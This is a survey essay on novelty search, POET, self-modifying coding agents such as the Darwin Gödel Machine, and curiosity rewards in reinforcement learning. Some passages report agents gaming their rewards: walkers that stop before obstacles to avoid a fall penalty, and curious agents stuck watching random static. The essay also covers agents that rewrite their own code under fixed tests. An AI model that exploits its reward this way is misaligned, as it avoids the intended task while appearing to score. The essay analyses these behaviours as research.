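Most networks could still qualify by solving the same easy maze. Brant and Stanley's 2020 revision treats each maze as a limited resource by capping how many networks can qualify by solving it. Once an easy maze reaches its cap, the next network has to solve a different one. This preserves diversity, much as a limited food supply might push newcomers to eat something else.

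The only objective here is a threshold for each population, and the thresholds move as the populations change. Wang and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The method does not select for networks that solve their mazes well. It also keeps a slightly harder maze only if a network in the current population can already solve it, so it discards mazes that some network could have learned to solve with a little practice.

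### POET

Wang and colleagues designed POET to give the solvers that practice. Its agents are neural networks that steer a simulated two-legged walker, seen from the side, over an obstacle course of gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own agent. The system starts with flat ground and an untrained network, and then repeats three operations:

1. Mutate some of the existing courses to make new ones, for example by widening the gaps.
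2. Train each agent on its own course.
3. Try the agents on one another's courses, and if a visitor outperforms the resident, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.

A course can produce altered copies once its agent scores at least 200 on it, and it counts as solved when an agent reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. A new course joins the population only if its starting agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are currently too hard or too easy. When more courses qualify than there is room for, Wang and colleagues say that the most novel get priority, but in describing their experiment they say that priority goes to the courses on which the agent scores lowest.

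Within each course, POET trains the walker by ordinary reward maximisation. At every step the walker gains reward for moving forward and loses a little for tilting its body or straining its motors, and it loses 100 if it falls. POET therefore has a threshold for admitting courses and a complete scalar reward within each one. Only the system as a whole has no objective, since no one specifies which course it should end up with.

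Transfer between courses improves agents that training alone leaves stuck. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a new course from the flat one by adding small stumps, and a copy of the crouching agent kept tripping over them. After several hundred iterations of training, the copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching agent and eventually scored 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the crouching agent separately for 3,000 iterations with no transfers. Without stumps to force it upright, it reached only 309.

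To test whether such exchanges matter overall, they ran POET three times with agents able to transfer between courses and three times without. Agents solved some of the courses in the hardest category in every run with transfer, and none in the runs without it. When POET tried visiting agents on a course, a visitor took over about half the time.

The researchers also trained new agents directly on courses that POET had solved. On three of these courses, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. Many of these agents had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, since standing still avoids the penalty for a fall. A curriculum that gradually raised the difficulty towards a chosen course did better, but it failed on the harder courses even with as much training as POET had used to reach them.

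These comparisons with direct training somewhat favour POET, because Wang and colleagues chose target courses that POET had already solved and then tested whether the other methods could solve them. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target. The comparison of POET with and without transfer is fairer, because both versions generated their own courses.

POET's courses vary in only five respects, such as stump height and gap width, and each has a maximum. Its title refers to "endlessly" generated environments, but it cannot create new kinds of obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

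### Coding agents that keep their ancestors

Researchers have since used the archive in systems that rewrite their own software. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks.

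The language model stays fixed while the code around it, which gives the model its tools and organises its work, evolves. In each round, the system selects parent agents from the archive. A separate language model reads the record of a task that a parent failed and proposes one improvement, which the parent then writes into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. This condition is a minimal criterion, since an agent that can't edit code can't modify itself. Related systems use a language model to judge which results are interesting, but this one admits every agent that meets the criterion.

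Performance enters when the system selects parents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the fraction of benchmark tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and already has four offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has none gets about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus", but it counts offspring and never compares what the agents do. They based the rule on Go-Explore, a game-playing algorithm that keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further.

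They removed parts of the system to find out what the archive contributes. The table gives the share of tasks that the best agent solved after 80 rounds on two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The initial agent solved 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 14.0 per cent on Polyglot.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
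| Archive, but always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the initial agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. But this version also kept only the most recent working agent, so one bad modification became the starting point for all later ones. The third row is more informative about stepping stones, because that version could always return to its best agent and still fell 10.3 points short on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Going by these figures, much of the archive's benefit comes from not losing good agents, and a smaller but substantial part comes from building on agents that look inferior. The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

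The data are limited for such a fine distinction. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without the archive. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, which suggests but doesn't prove that an 8-point gap is more than luck.

Another weakness of the SWE-bench figures is that they come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable, which OpenAI dropped as flawed in February 2026. The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an OpenAI audit that found tests that rejected correct solutions, and evidence that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes 50 per cent hard to interpret as a level of skill. The comparison between versions is less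 affected, because they were all tested on the same benchmark and rank in the same order on Polyglot.

### The benchmark as an objective

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the archive of stepping stones from the novelty search tradition but relies on an objective. It scores every variant on a benchmark, sets a threshold for entering the archive, and favours high scorers for reproduction. All agents compete on one scale, whereas MAP-Elites compares quality only within a niche.

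Zhang and colleagues justify the benchmark by assuming that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. That is reasonable, but an agent can score well and still produce weak descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) says that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from 2025, addresses this mismatch. It judges an agent by the combined results of its whole branch of descendants. An agent that solves 30 per cent of the tasks but has excellent descendants can then rank above one that solves 40 per cent but has weak ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the name to Huxley's notion of clades, the biological term for such branches. The measure takes later generations into account, but it still relies on their benchmark scores.

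The assumption is much less plausible outside programming, since an agent that gets better at reviewing papers won't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let their agents edit the procedure that proposes modifications as well as the code that does the task. They tested the system on two unfamiliar jobs, predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted particular papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The final robot test rewarded height, so an agent could get stuck on making the robot stand tall, which scores fairly well, and never discover that jumping scores better.

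They too ran a version without the archive, in which each new agent replaced the last. Over five runs, its median test score was 0.0 on paper review and 0.116 on robot rewards, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system. The differences are statistically significant, but the runs without an archive varied widely, with a 95 per cent confidence interval on paper review from 0.0 to 0.560. The starting agent scored zero on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format. Part of the gap therefore depends on whether a run fixed the format, and a run that keeps only its latest agent has fewer chances to do so.

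*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) objects that these systems use the archive only as a leaderboard for choosing the next parent. The archive also records how different agents attempted the same task, and the paper proposes comparing those attempts to find out which inherited traits led to different results. This revives novelty search's comparison of behaviour, but uses it to guide the next modification rather than to reward difference.

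In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could change neither the tests nor the rule for selecting parents. An earlier paper, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had already proposed loosening the first constraint by evolving the tasks together with the agents, as POET does with its obstacle courses. Self-improvement would then no longer depend on a single objective.

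## The view that adaptation includes search without an objective

Most successors to novelty search combine the search for variety with some measure of performance. Some researchers think natural adaptation also combines the two, and that reinforcement learning has concentrated on performance and neglected the search for variety. Their argument builds on a criticism from within the field of reinforcement learning.

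### Three dogmas

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that three assumptions have shaped the field. The first is a habit of modelling environments and neglecting agents. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no comparable model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular learning algorithm, is one way an agent might work, but it doesn't define what an agent is.

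The second dogma treats learning as finding a solution and then stopping. For example, a program learns backgammon by playing a vast number of games, and its designers no longer need it to learn once it plays well enough. MDPs encourage this view because every MDP has at least one optimal policy, which gives learning an end point to aim for.

The third dogma is the reward hypothesis. Abel and colleagues admit that it is hardly a dogma, since it began as an open hypothesis to organise people's thinking. They would abandon the other two dogmas entirely, but they ask only that researchers learn what the reward hypothesis rules out before relying on it.

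"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" proposes replacing its second dogma, that learning means finding a solution to a task, with a view of learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving without ever reaching a final solution. The paper leaves open for the field how to define adaptation precisely, how to distinguish it from other forms of learning, and how to measure progress when there is no optimum to compare against.

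Without a definition of "adaptation", the proposal may change very little. Abel and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's explanation that an agent can always be trying to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum. Such an agent never stops learning but is still an ordinary reward maximiser, so "adaptation" could simply mean optimisation that never finishes.

### Two engines

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2026), the computer scientist Mani Hamidi and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon draw on evolutionary computation for a definition of adaptation that does make a difference. They suspect that Abel and colleagues passed over this literature because evolution works across generations and reinforcement learning works within a lifetime. They try to bridge this gap with theories of selection among patterns of brain activity.

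On their account, adaptation is a search driven by "two complementary engines", one that optimises fitness and another that generates diversity without an objective. Flight illustrates why they include both. Insects, birds and bats all fly, but with very different wings. Optimisation can explain how bats' wings improved, but it does little to explain why several kinds of wing evolved and persisted.

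The second engine has three mechanisms:

- **Niching.** A population escapes competition by taking up a way of life that few others follow, as when a bird begins to eat seeds that its neighbours cannot crack. Hamidi and Deacon compare this to a company that creates a new kind of product so that it needn't fight over an old one.
- **Coevolution.** Organisms change the niches they live in, and the changed niches then favour different organisms. Brant and Stanley's evolving mazes and POET's obstacle courses put this into algorithms.
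- **Minimal criteria.** An organism either survives and reproduces or it doesn't. The idea comes from *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, the 2010 paper on minimal criteria novelty search, which describes natural evolution as a process that finds many ways of meeting the same basic requirements.

Hamidi and Deacon picture optimisation as a pull and open-ended search as a push. In optimisation, search paths spiral in towards a solution. In open-ended search, the paths move away from places already visited and split into separate niches, and no single ranking covers all the niches.

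A searcher on a line from 0 to 8 shows the difference. If the target is at 6 and each step halves the distance to it, a searcher starting from 0 visits 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and continues in ever smaller steps. If the searcher instead ignores the target and always goes to the point farthest from anywhere already visited, it goes from 0 to 8, then to 4, then to 2 and 6 in either order, and then to the odd numbers. This search reaches the target but doesn't stay there. It also needs the line to have an end, for the same reason that novelty search needed the maze's walls.

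The two engines are harder to separate in nature than in this example. The bird that switches to tougher seeds raises more young, so ordinary selection for fitness explains the switch. Because an organism's success depends on what its neighbours are doing, niching then looks more like a result of the first engine than a second one. Hamidi and Deacon could reasonably reply that after the switch the two populations no longer share a measure of success. Optimisation with a fixed objective can't produce that result, though optimisation with a shifting one might. Hamidi and Deacon also count genetic drift and relaxed selection among the sources of diversity. Neither depends on a fitness advantage, so they are better candidates for a separate engine, but biologists dispute how much complexity they explain, as part of the debate over passive and driven trends.

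### Good enough instead of best

Hamidi and Deacon draw on the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon for their model of adaptation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon attacked the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows almost everything relevant to a decision, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon thought that real decision-makers satisfice, or take something good enough. For example, a woman satisfices if she needs £300,000 for her house and sells it to the first person who offers that much. A year later Simon applied the idea to animals, writing that "organisms adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'".

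The minimal criterion is an algorithmic version of this idea. It explains the variety of living things, since many different designs can pass the same test.

Satisficing is still an incomplete model of evolution. Simon was writing about organisms that learn and choose, whereas natural selection also depends on differences among organisms that have already met the criterion. If one mouse leaves six surviving young and another leaves two, a pure threshold would treat them as equal because both have met the criterion, but the first contributes three times as much to the next generation. Hamidi and Deacon can accept this, because they assign the comparison between such organisms to the first engine.

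A more awkward problem is that satisficing, as Simon first described it, ends the search once the chooser finds an acceptable option, which is the second dogma with a lower standard. In a later version, the standard rises after success and falls after failure. This keeps the search going but doesn't favor trying anything different. Satisficing can therefore explain why evolution tolerates variety, but mutation, niching and coevolution have to produce it. Plain novelty search doesn't satisfice, since it ranks every candidate by novelty and breeds from the highest-ranked. Novelty search with a minimal criterion added fits Hamidi and Deacon's description best.

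### Uncertainty without probabilities

The best reason to want search without an objective alongside optimisation is that it might handle situations that optimisation can't. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make this argument at length in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search, both contributed to the paper.

The "Knightian" in their title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from uncertainty. Risk is what a roulette player faces, who can work out the odds of where the ball will land. Knightian uncertainty covers events to which nobody can attach a probability, often because nobody has thought of them. Lehman and colleagues borrow an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, no one could have estimated the chance of its invention, because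 anyone able to describe the event would already have invented the wheel.

Lehman and colleagues argue that several standard assumptions of reinforcement learning leave no room for such events, and they contrast each with evolution.

| Assumption | What it leaves out | The contrast with evolution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will act in the same unchanging environment it trained in | New kinds of situation | Other organisms keep changing the environment |
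| Later rewards count for less | Distant consequences | A lineage can fail after millions of years |
| Each trial, or episode, is separate from the rest | Lasting effects, such as wear on a robot's motors | Offspring inherit a changed world, such as a pond behind a beaver's dam |
| The agent should maximise expected reward | The difference between steady and erratic results | A lineage that dies out once cannot recover |

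The second assumption comes from the discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004, so the agent would accept a loss of 10,000 1,000 steps later for a gain of 1 now.

The fourth can mislead even when the odds are known. Suppose that one type of plant leaves three offspring in an ordinary year and none in a drought, while a hardier type leaves 1.5 on average in an ordinary year and one in a drought. If droughts come one year in ten, the first type averages 2.7 offspring a year and the second 1.45. Expected value favours the first type by a wide margin, and the first drought wipes it out. (This is still risk in Knight's sense, since the example gives the chance of a drought. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody would have thought to put droughts in the table.)

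Hamidi and Deacon, following Lehman and colleagues, overstate the case when they say that the MDP excludes Knightian uncertainty by its axioms. Only the first row of the table concerns the model of the environment, while the other three concern what researchers usually ask the agent to maximise, and there are alternatives to that. For example, some algorithms maximise average reward without discounting, though Lehman and colleagues point out that these usually assume the agent can recover from any mistake.

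Even a fixed environment can surprise an agent. The agent doesn't need to know the MDP that describes its world, so a world full of surprises for it could still be one enormous MDP. Researchers exclude the unforeseen when they write down an environment and both train and test the agent in it, because someone had to think of everything that environment contains.

Lehman and colleagues make essentially this complaint about the many extensions of the MDP. Robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for noise in its sensors, but a researcher decides how much noise and what kind. Meta-learning trains an agent on a range of tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, but a researcher picks the range. Their criticism therefore applies to common practice, even if not to the mathematics.

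An older objection is that Knight's distinction is not worth drawing. The economist Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues ask what basis a cave dweller would have had for estimating the year someone would invent the graphics processor. Friedman could reply that he only meant "as if" and never supposed that people actually calculate these probabilities. But his claim covers only conceivable events, and the dispute is about events that nobody has conceived of.

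Lehman and colleagues argue that people can prepare for events they cannot foresee, because some policies are less fragile than others, whatever goes wrong. Their example is an aeroplane that carries more fuel than its route requires. The spare fuel is a small waste on a normal day, but it helps in many emergencies, including ones the airline never imagined.

### How lineages meet the unforeseen

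Evolution has no foresight, but many organisms cope with conditions their ancestors never met. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. They outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

Lehman and colleagues explain such cases by a strategy they call diversify-and-filter. Each organism's genome is in effect a bet on how to persist. Evolution keeps producing new and different bets, and events eliminate the bad ones. This continues because organisms also create surprises for one another, as when a new predator or a taller tree changes the situation for everything nearby, and because the search can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. Any bet can eventually fail. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years before they died out, a decline that Lehman and colleagues attribute to better-adapted rivals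 and predators such as early jawed fish.

They contrast this with anticipate-and-train, the usual method in machine learning. Developers collect as many situations as they can think of, train one policy on all of them, and deploy it, hoping it will generalise to the rest. Many copies of one policy can all fail in the same way. If a fleet of self-driving cars runs the same software and meets the same freak weather, all the cars may fail on the same day.

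The biological examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People noticed zebra mussels because the mussels thrived, and would have had little reason to notice a species that reached the lakes in a ballast tank and died there. Survivors of past shocks will look well prepared for shocks even if they survived largely by luck. To show that diversify-and-filter makes organisms robust, one would need to know how often they fail in unfamiliar conditions, and Lehman and colleagues give no such figures. Their case is stronger for life as a whole, which has come through every catastrophe so far because something always survived. Life can be robust in this sense even if almost every individual lineage dies out.

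The main question is whether training on a wide enough range of situations can do the same job. Lehman and colleagues concede that large language models have got much further this way than their theory would suggest. As evidence of a remaining weakness, they cite ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised skills would be of little help. They say such models had done badly on it until recently. But this evidence was already weakening when they wrote, since they also cite a 2024 report by the AI researcher François Chollet that o3, an OpenAI model, had achieved a breakthrough high score on the test. A defender of the theory can say that once a puzzle format is public, developers can anticipate it and train for it, so it no longer tests how models respond to the unforeseen. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any published benchmark would stop being evidence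 against the models soon after its release.

None of these researchers wants to give up optimisation. Hamidi and Deacon keep it as one of the two engines, and they regard planning and gradient-based training as powerful tools wherever the objective is clear. In their account, the other engine supplies new building blocks and objectives, which optimisation then exploits. Lehman and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending evolutionary algorithms over other kinds of machine learning. Most evolutionary algorithms have the same blind spot, because they search for the best policy in a fixed environment and their populations soon converge on one type.

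### Can a process with no goal be goal-directed?

Hamidi and Deacon describe open-ended evolution as a distinct kind of goal-directed behaviour. They also say that it has no objective, which sounds like a contradiction.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, reject reproduction, the obvious candidate, as evolution's objective because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single-celled ones. If reproduction were the objective, most of what we call evolutionary progress would be decline. The argument counts against measuring all of life on one scale. It doesn't rule out selection for reproduction within a species, because an elephant competes with other elephants and not with bacteria. Lehman and Stanley partly concede this when they say that evolution does optimise reproduction, but that reproduction has little to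 do with what makes evolution's inventions interesting.

They also describe a human process, the website Picbreeder, where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, starting from random images or from pictures that others have published. Each visitor has preferences, but the process as a whole has no goal. Visitors have produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, though the immediate ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else. Visitors who set out to breed a particular kind of object were often frustrated. When researchers set the finished pictures as objectives for the same algorithm, it could not effectively evolve them again.

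Hamidi and Deacon draw a similar division in living things, between two levels of goals. An organism's terminal goal is to persist, which means surviving long enough to replicate. ("Terminal" here means the end that other goals serve, although elsewhere in the paper "terminal search" means search that finishes at a solution.) Its instrumental goals are the many things it must do to persist. A bacterium, for example, has to move towards food, balance its water and salts, and keep its temperature and acidity within limits. In the usual picture, the terminal goal operates across generations and the instrumental goals within a lifetime, though Hamidi and Deacon think that selection inside the brain would blur this line. They also argue, from the axioms behind the reward hypothesis, that a scalar reward can fail to represent goals at either level.

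The instrumental goals are goals in a fairly plain sense. If a bacterium takes in too much water, something has gone wrong for it, and it responds in ways that tend to restore the balance. It would respond differently if it had taken in too little. One can say much the same of an organism's persistence, since the organism repairs damage and avoids danger.

Nothing comparable is true of evolution as a process. When the trilobites died out, no evolutionary mechanism acted to bring them back, and evolution contains no standard by which their loss was a failure. The push away from occupied niches gives evolution a direction but not a goal, just as a gas released in the corner of a room spreads away from where it is densest until it fills the room, without having a goal.

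So "goal-directed" fits the organisms better than it fits the search that produced them. Hamidi and Deacon come close to saying this later in the same paper, where they call evolution non-teleological (without purposes) and conclude that it cannot be the agent they are looking for. They turn instead to the organism and the physics of how it maintains itself.

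## The view that intrinsic motivation is a kind of reward

Many researchers in reinforcement learning would say that intrinsic motivation is a kind of reward and needs no separate mechanism. In their view, an animal explores because it finds exploring rewarding, and it finds exploring rewarding because curious ancestors left more offspring. Novelty is then a source of reward alongside food and warmth, and an engineer can make a machine curious by choosing the right reward function.

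### Reward as the source of every ability

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the boldest version of this case in *Reward is Enough* (2021). Their hypothesis, as quoted in lecture slides from McGill University (2022), is that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". It goes further than Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about what goals are, because it also tries to explain where abilities such as perception and language come from.

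AI researchers have usually given each ability its own training target, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word. According to later slides from McGill University, this brought great progress in separate areas, but the pieces proved very difficult to combine. *Reward is Enough* raises the possibility that a single problem, the pursuit of reward, lies behind all of these abilities. One example in the slides is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do that for months, the robot would have to recognise dirty plates, remember where they belong and understand a request to leave the stove alone. No one would need to reward these abilities separately, because each makes the kitchen cleaner. Curiosity would not need its own reward either, because a robot that has looked in every cupboard will find the dishcloths sooner.

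In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues read *Reward is enough* as claiming that reward maximisation suffices for all intelligence, natural and artificial. They object to the assumption that the reward can be a single number, but largely do not challenge the link between reward and intelligence.

The harder problem for curiosity is how learning gets started. A robot that already knew its kitchen could work out that searching cupboards leads to reward, but a new robot has no evidence of this. If it is rewarded only for cleanliness, it may never open a cupboard.

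Animals don't seem to learn curiosity by associating exploration with food, as psychologists once thought they might. Singh and colleagues review two findings against this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the association. A learned reward also loses its effect unless it keeps leading to the original reward, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without leading to food. Rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar places. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motivation to explore is a product of evolution, like the taste for food.

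### A reward that evolution could find

Their optimal reward framework turns this conclusion into mathematics. It involves two searches, one inside the other. During its life an agent learns how to get as much reward as it can. Across many lives, an outer search looks for the reward function whose learners end up fittest:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of one agent's life while it learns with r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life, such as the amount of food eaten. The expectation E averages over the environments the agent might be born into and over chance events in each.

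One candidate for r rewards the agent only for fitness, for example 1 for each meal. Since the outer search includes this candidate, the best reward can never do worse than it, and can do better because real learners are limited. With unlimited time, an unchanging world and complete information, an agent rewarded only for meals would eventually find the best way to get them. An animal has a short life and sees little of its surroundings, so rewarding intermediate steps may help. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues cite, similarly argued that a person who understood the world perfectly would do best by wanting only descendants, but that for everyone else it is useful to want food and sex as well.

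Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box held food. An agent that opened it had one time step to eat before the food escaped, and then had to wait for the box to close again. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and open or closed boxes.

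In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Nothing it did in that period could raise its fitness, but the best reward function still favoured opening boxes. The agent received a reward of −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step and −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half open. Agents with this reward function played with the boxes during the empty period, learned the way to them, and were ready when food appeared. They ended up fitter than agents with the best reward function that rewarded only eating. Some other reward functions produced still more box-opening, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

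The second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three short corridors, and each time it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it. Its reward was a weighted sum of two parts, one for eating and one for doing something it had not done lately:

r = β₁ · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

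where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action at once earns 0 for the second part, and returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on unfamiliar actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
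| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a model of the world that wrongly predicted food where it had found food before, and it got stuck. The reward for unfamiliar actions kept a bird moving from corridor to corridor. This reward depends on what the bird did some time ago, so it isn't Markov unless the bird's state includes a record of its past actions.

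These results show that a reward for novelty can serve fitness better than a reward for fitness does, but not that such a reward would evolve. Singh and colleagues searched the possible rewards systematically instead of simulating evolution, and they included the term for unfamiliar actions because they expected it to help. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by simulating birth and death. There, too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, while scarcer food, and food that moved periodically, led to smaller rewards for movement. Those rewards were only for eating and moving, and a reward for curiosity has yet to be tested in a similar way.

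### Four measures of what is interesting

An engineer who wants a curious agent has to decide what its reward should measure. Different choices make the agent behave very differently, although critics say that any of them only replaces one designed objective with another.

The simplest design rewards rarity. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define the novelty of a state z as

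r = −log(N(z) / N)

where N(z) is the number of times the agent has visited z and N is its total number of visits to all states.

A second design rewards prediction error, or surprise. Deepak Pathak and his colleagues introduced a well-known version, which Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, write as

r = (η/2) · ‖F(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖

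The function φ is a neural network that reduces an observation to a short list of features. F predicts the next features from the current ones and the agent's action, and η sets the size of the reward. Another network is trained to predict the agent's action from the features, which encourages φ to keep information about what the agent's actions affect.

Surprise alone can't distinguish what an agent has yet to learn from what it can never learn. Schmidhuber therefore proposed rewarding learning progress, an idea that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed for robots. Belikov gives a simple approximation:

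r = ‖f_old(s, a) − s′‖ − ‖f_new(s, a) − s′‖

Here f_old and f_new are the agent's predictions before and after it learns from what it just saw, and s′ is what actually happened. The reward is how much the prediction error shrank.

Empowerment, the fourth measure, rewards control. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's action A can carry about the next state S′:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

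The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Empowerment is high when the agent can bring about many different outcomes and predict which action leads to each. If four actions lead reliably to four different squares, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Suppose a robot has made 64 visits to a corridor, 32 to a panel of four switches and 32 to a television that shows random static. The corridor offers only two moves, and the robot predicts their results perfectly. Each switch lights a different lamp. The robot's average prediction error is 0.8 at both the panel and the television. With practice, the error falls to 0.5 at the panel but stays at 0.8 at the television. Nothing the robot does affects the television picture.

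| Measure | Corridor | Switches | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity (in bits) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction error before practice | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Empowerment (in bits) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The switches and the television score equally on rarity and prediction error, but the switches score higher on learning progress and empowerment. After more practice, the robot will know which switch lights which lamp, so its learning progress at the panel will be zero, but its empowerment there will still be 2 bits.

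### The noisy television

Once the robot has learned what the switches do, only the television still surprises it. If it is rewarded for prediction error, it will keep watching the static. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. It can also affect a reward for rarity if the agent counts every new pattern of static as a new state.

Yuri Burda and his colleagues tested this by giving a curious agent a television whose channel it could change. Metoyer (2026) recounts in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* that the television drastically slowed the agent's learning, although some agents still learned to get the task reward. Pathak's features may offer some protection against static that the agent can't influence, because little in φ's training favors encoding it. They are less likely to help when the agent can change the channel, because the picture then depends on its actions.

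Learning progress resists the problem because practice doesn't make random static more predictable. The reward depends on the error shrinking, and here the error stays high, so the reward stays near zero. The reward is also near zero for anything the agent already knows, so the agent is rewarded mainly for what it can currently learn.

This protection depends on what counts as learning. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. Each throw tells the agent which of six faces came up, which is about 2.6 bits of information about the current state of the world, but after enough throws the agent learns nothing more about how dice behave. An agent rewarded for information about the state could throw the die forever, whereas one rewarded for improving its predictions would eventually stop.

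### One learner or a population

These four rewards resemble novelty search but work differently. A rarity bonus compares each state with the agent's past, step by step, and wears off as states become familiar, whereas novelty search compares a candidate's whole performance with those of other candidates.

A rarity bonus and novelty search can score the same robot differently. Suppose a robot takes an unexplored route through a maze but stops where many others have stopped. A rarity bonus rewards it all along the route. Novelty search gives it a low score if the behaviour characterisation is the final position, because the route then doesn't count.

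Le Tolguenec and colleagues built Curiosity-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that uses the prediction-error reward. It adds up the prediction error over each candidate's trial and selects candidates by a mixture of that total and the task reward. All the candidates share one prediction network, so a route that one has explored produces less prediction error for the others. Researchers do not have to choose a behaviour characterisation, but the predictions still depend on the features that the network learns.

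They compared Curiosity-ES with a version that used novelty in the final state and with a single reinforcement learner that received the surprise bonus. The tests were three mazes and three robot tasks, such as swinging a ball into a cup, and an agent earned no task reward until it succeeded. Curiosity-ES found successful behaviour on all six. The novelty version did so on five, but its solutions tended to stop becoming more efficient. The single learner succeeded on only two. In the mazes, its prediction network learned faster than the agent explored, so the bonus faded and the agent was left exploring by random actions. These results suggest that a population helps, but the single learner also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having many candidates.

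### Curiosity and control in the same world

Mantiuk and colleagues compared novelty, empowerment and information gain, which is related to learning progress and rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty. Their simulated agents moved through a grid with lava, which killed them, and ice, which made them slip at random. A narrow gap led out of the starting area.

The first set of agents had a fixed description of their position and direction, and explored for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The agent rewarded for information gain explored most thoroughly but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn its odds and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. With the two rewards added together, the agent explored most of the grid and discovered more places per death than with either reward alone.

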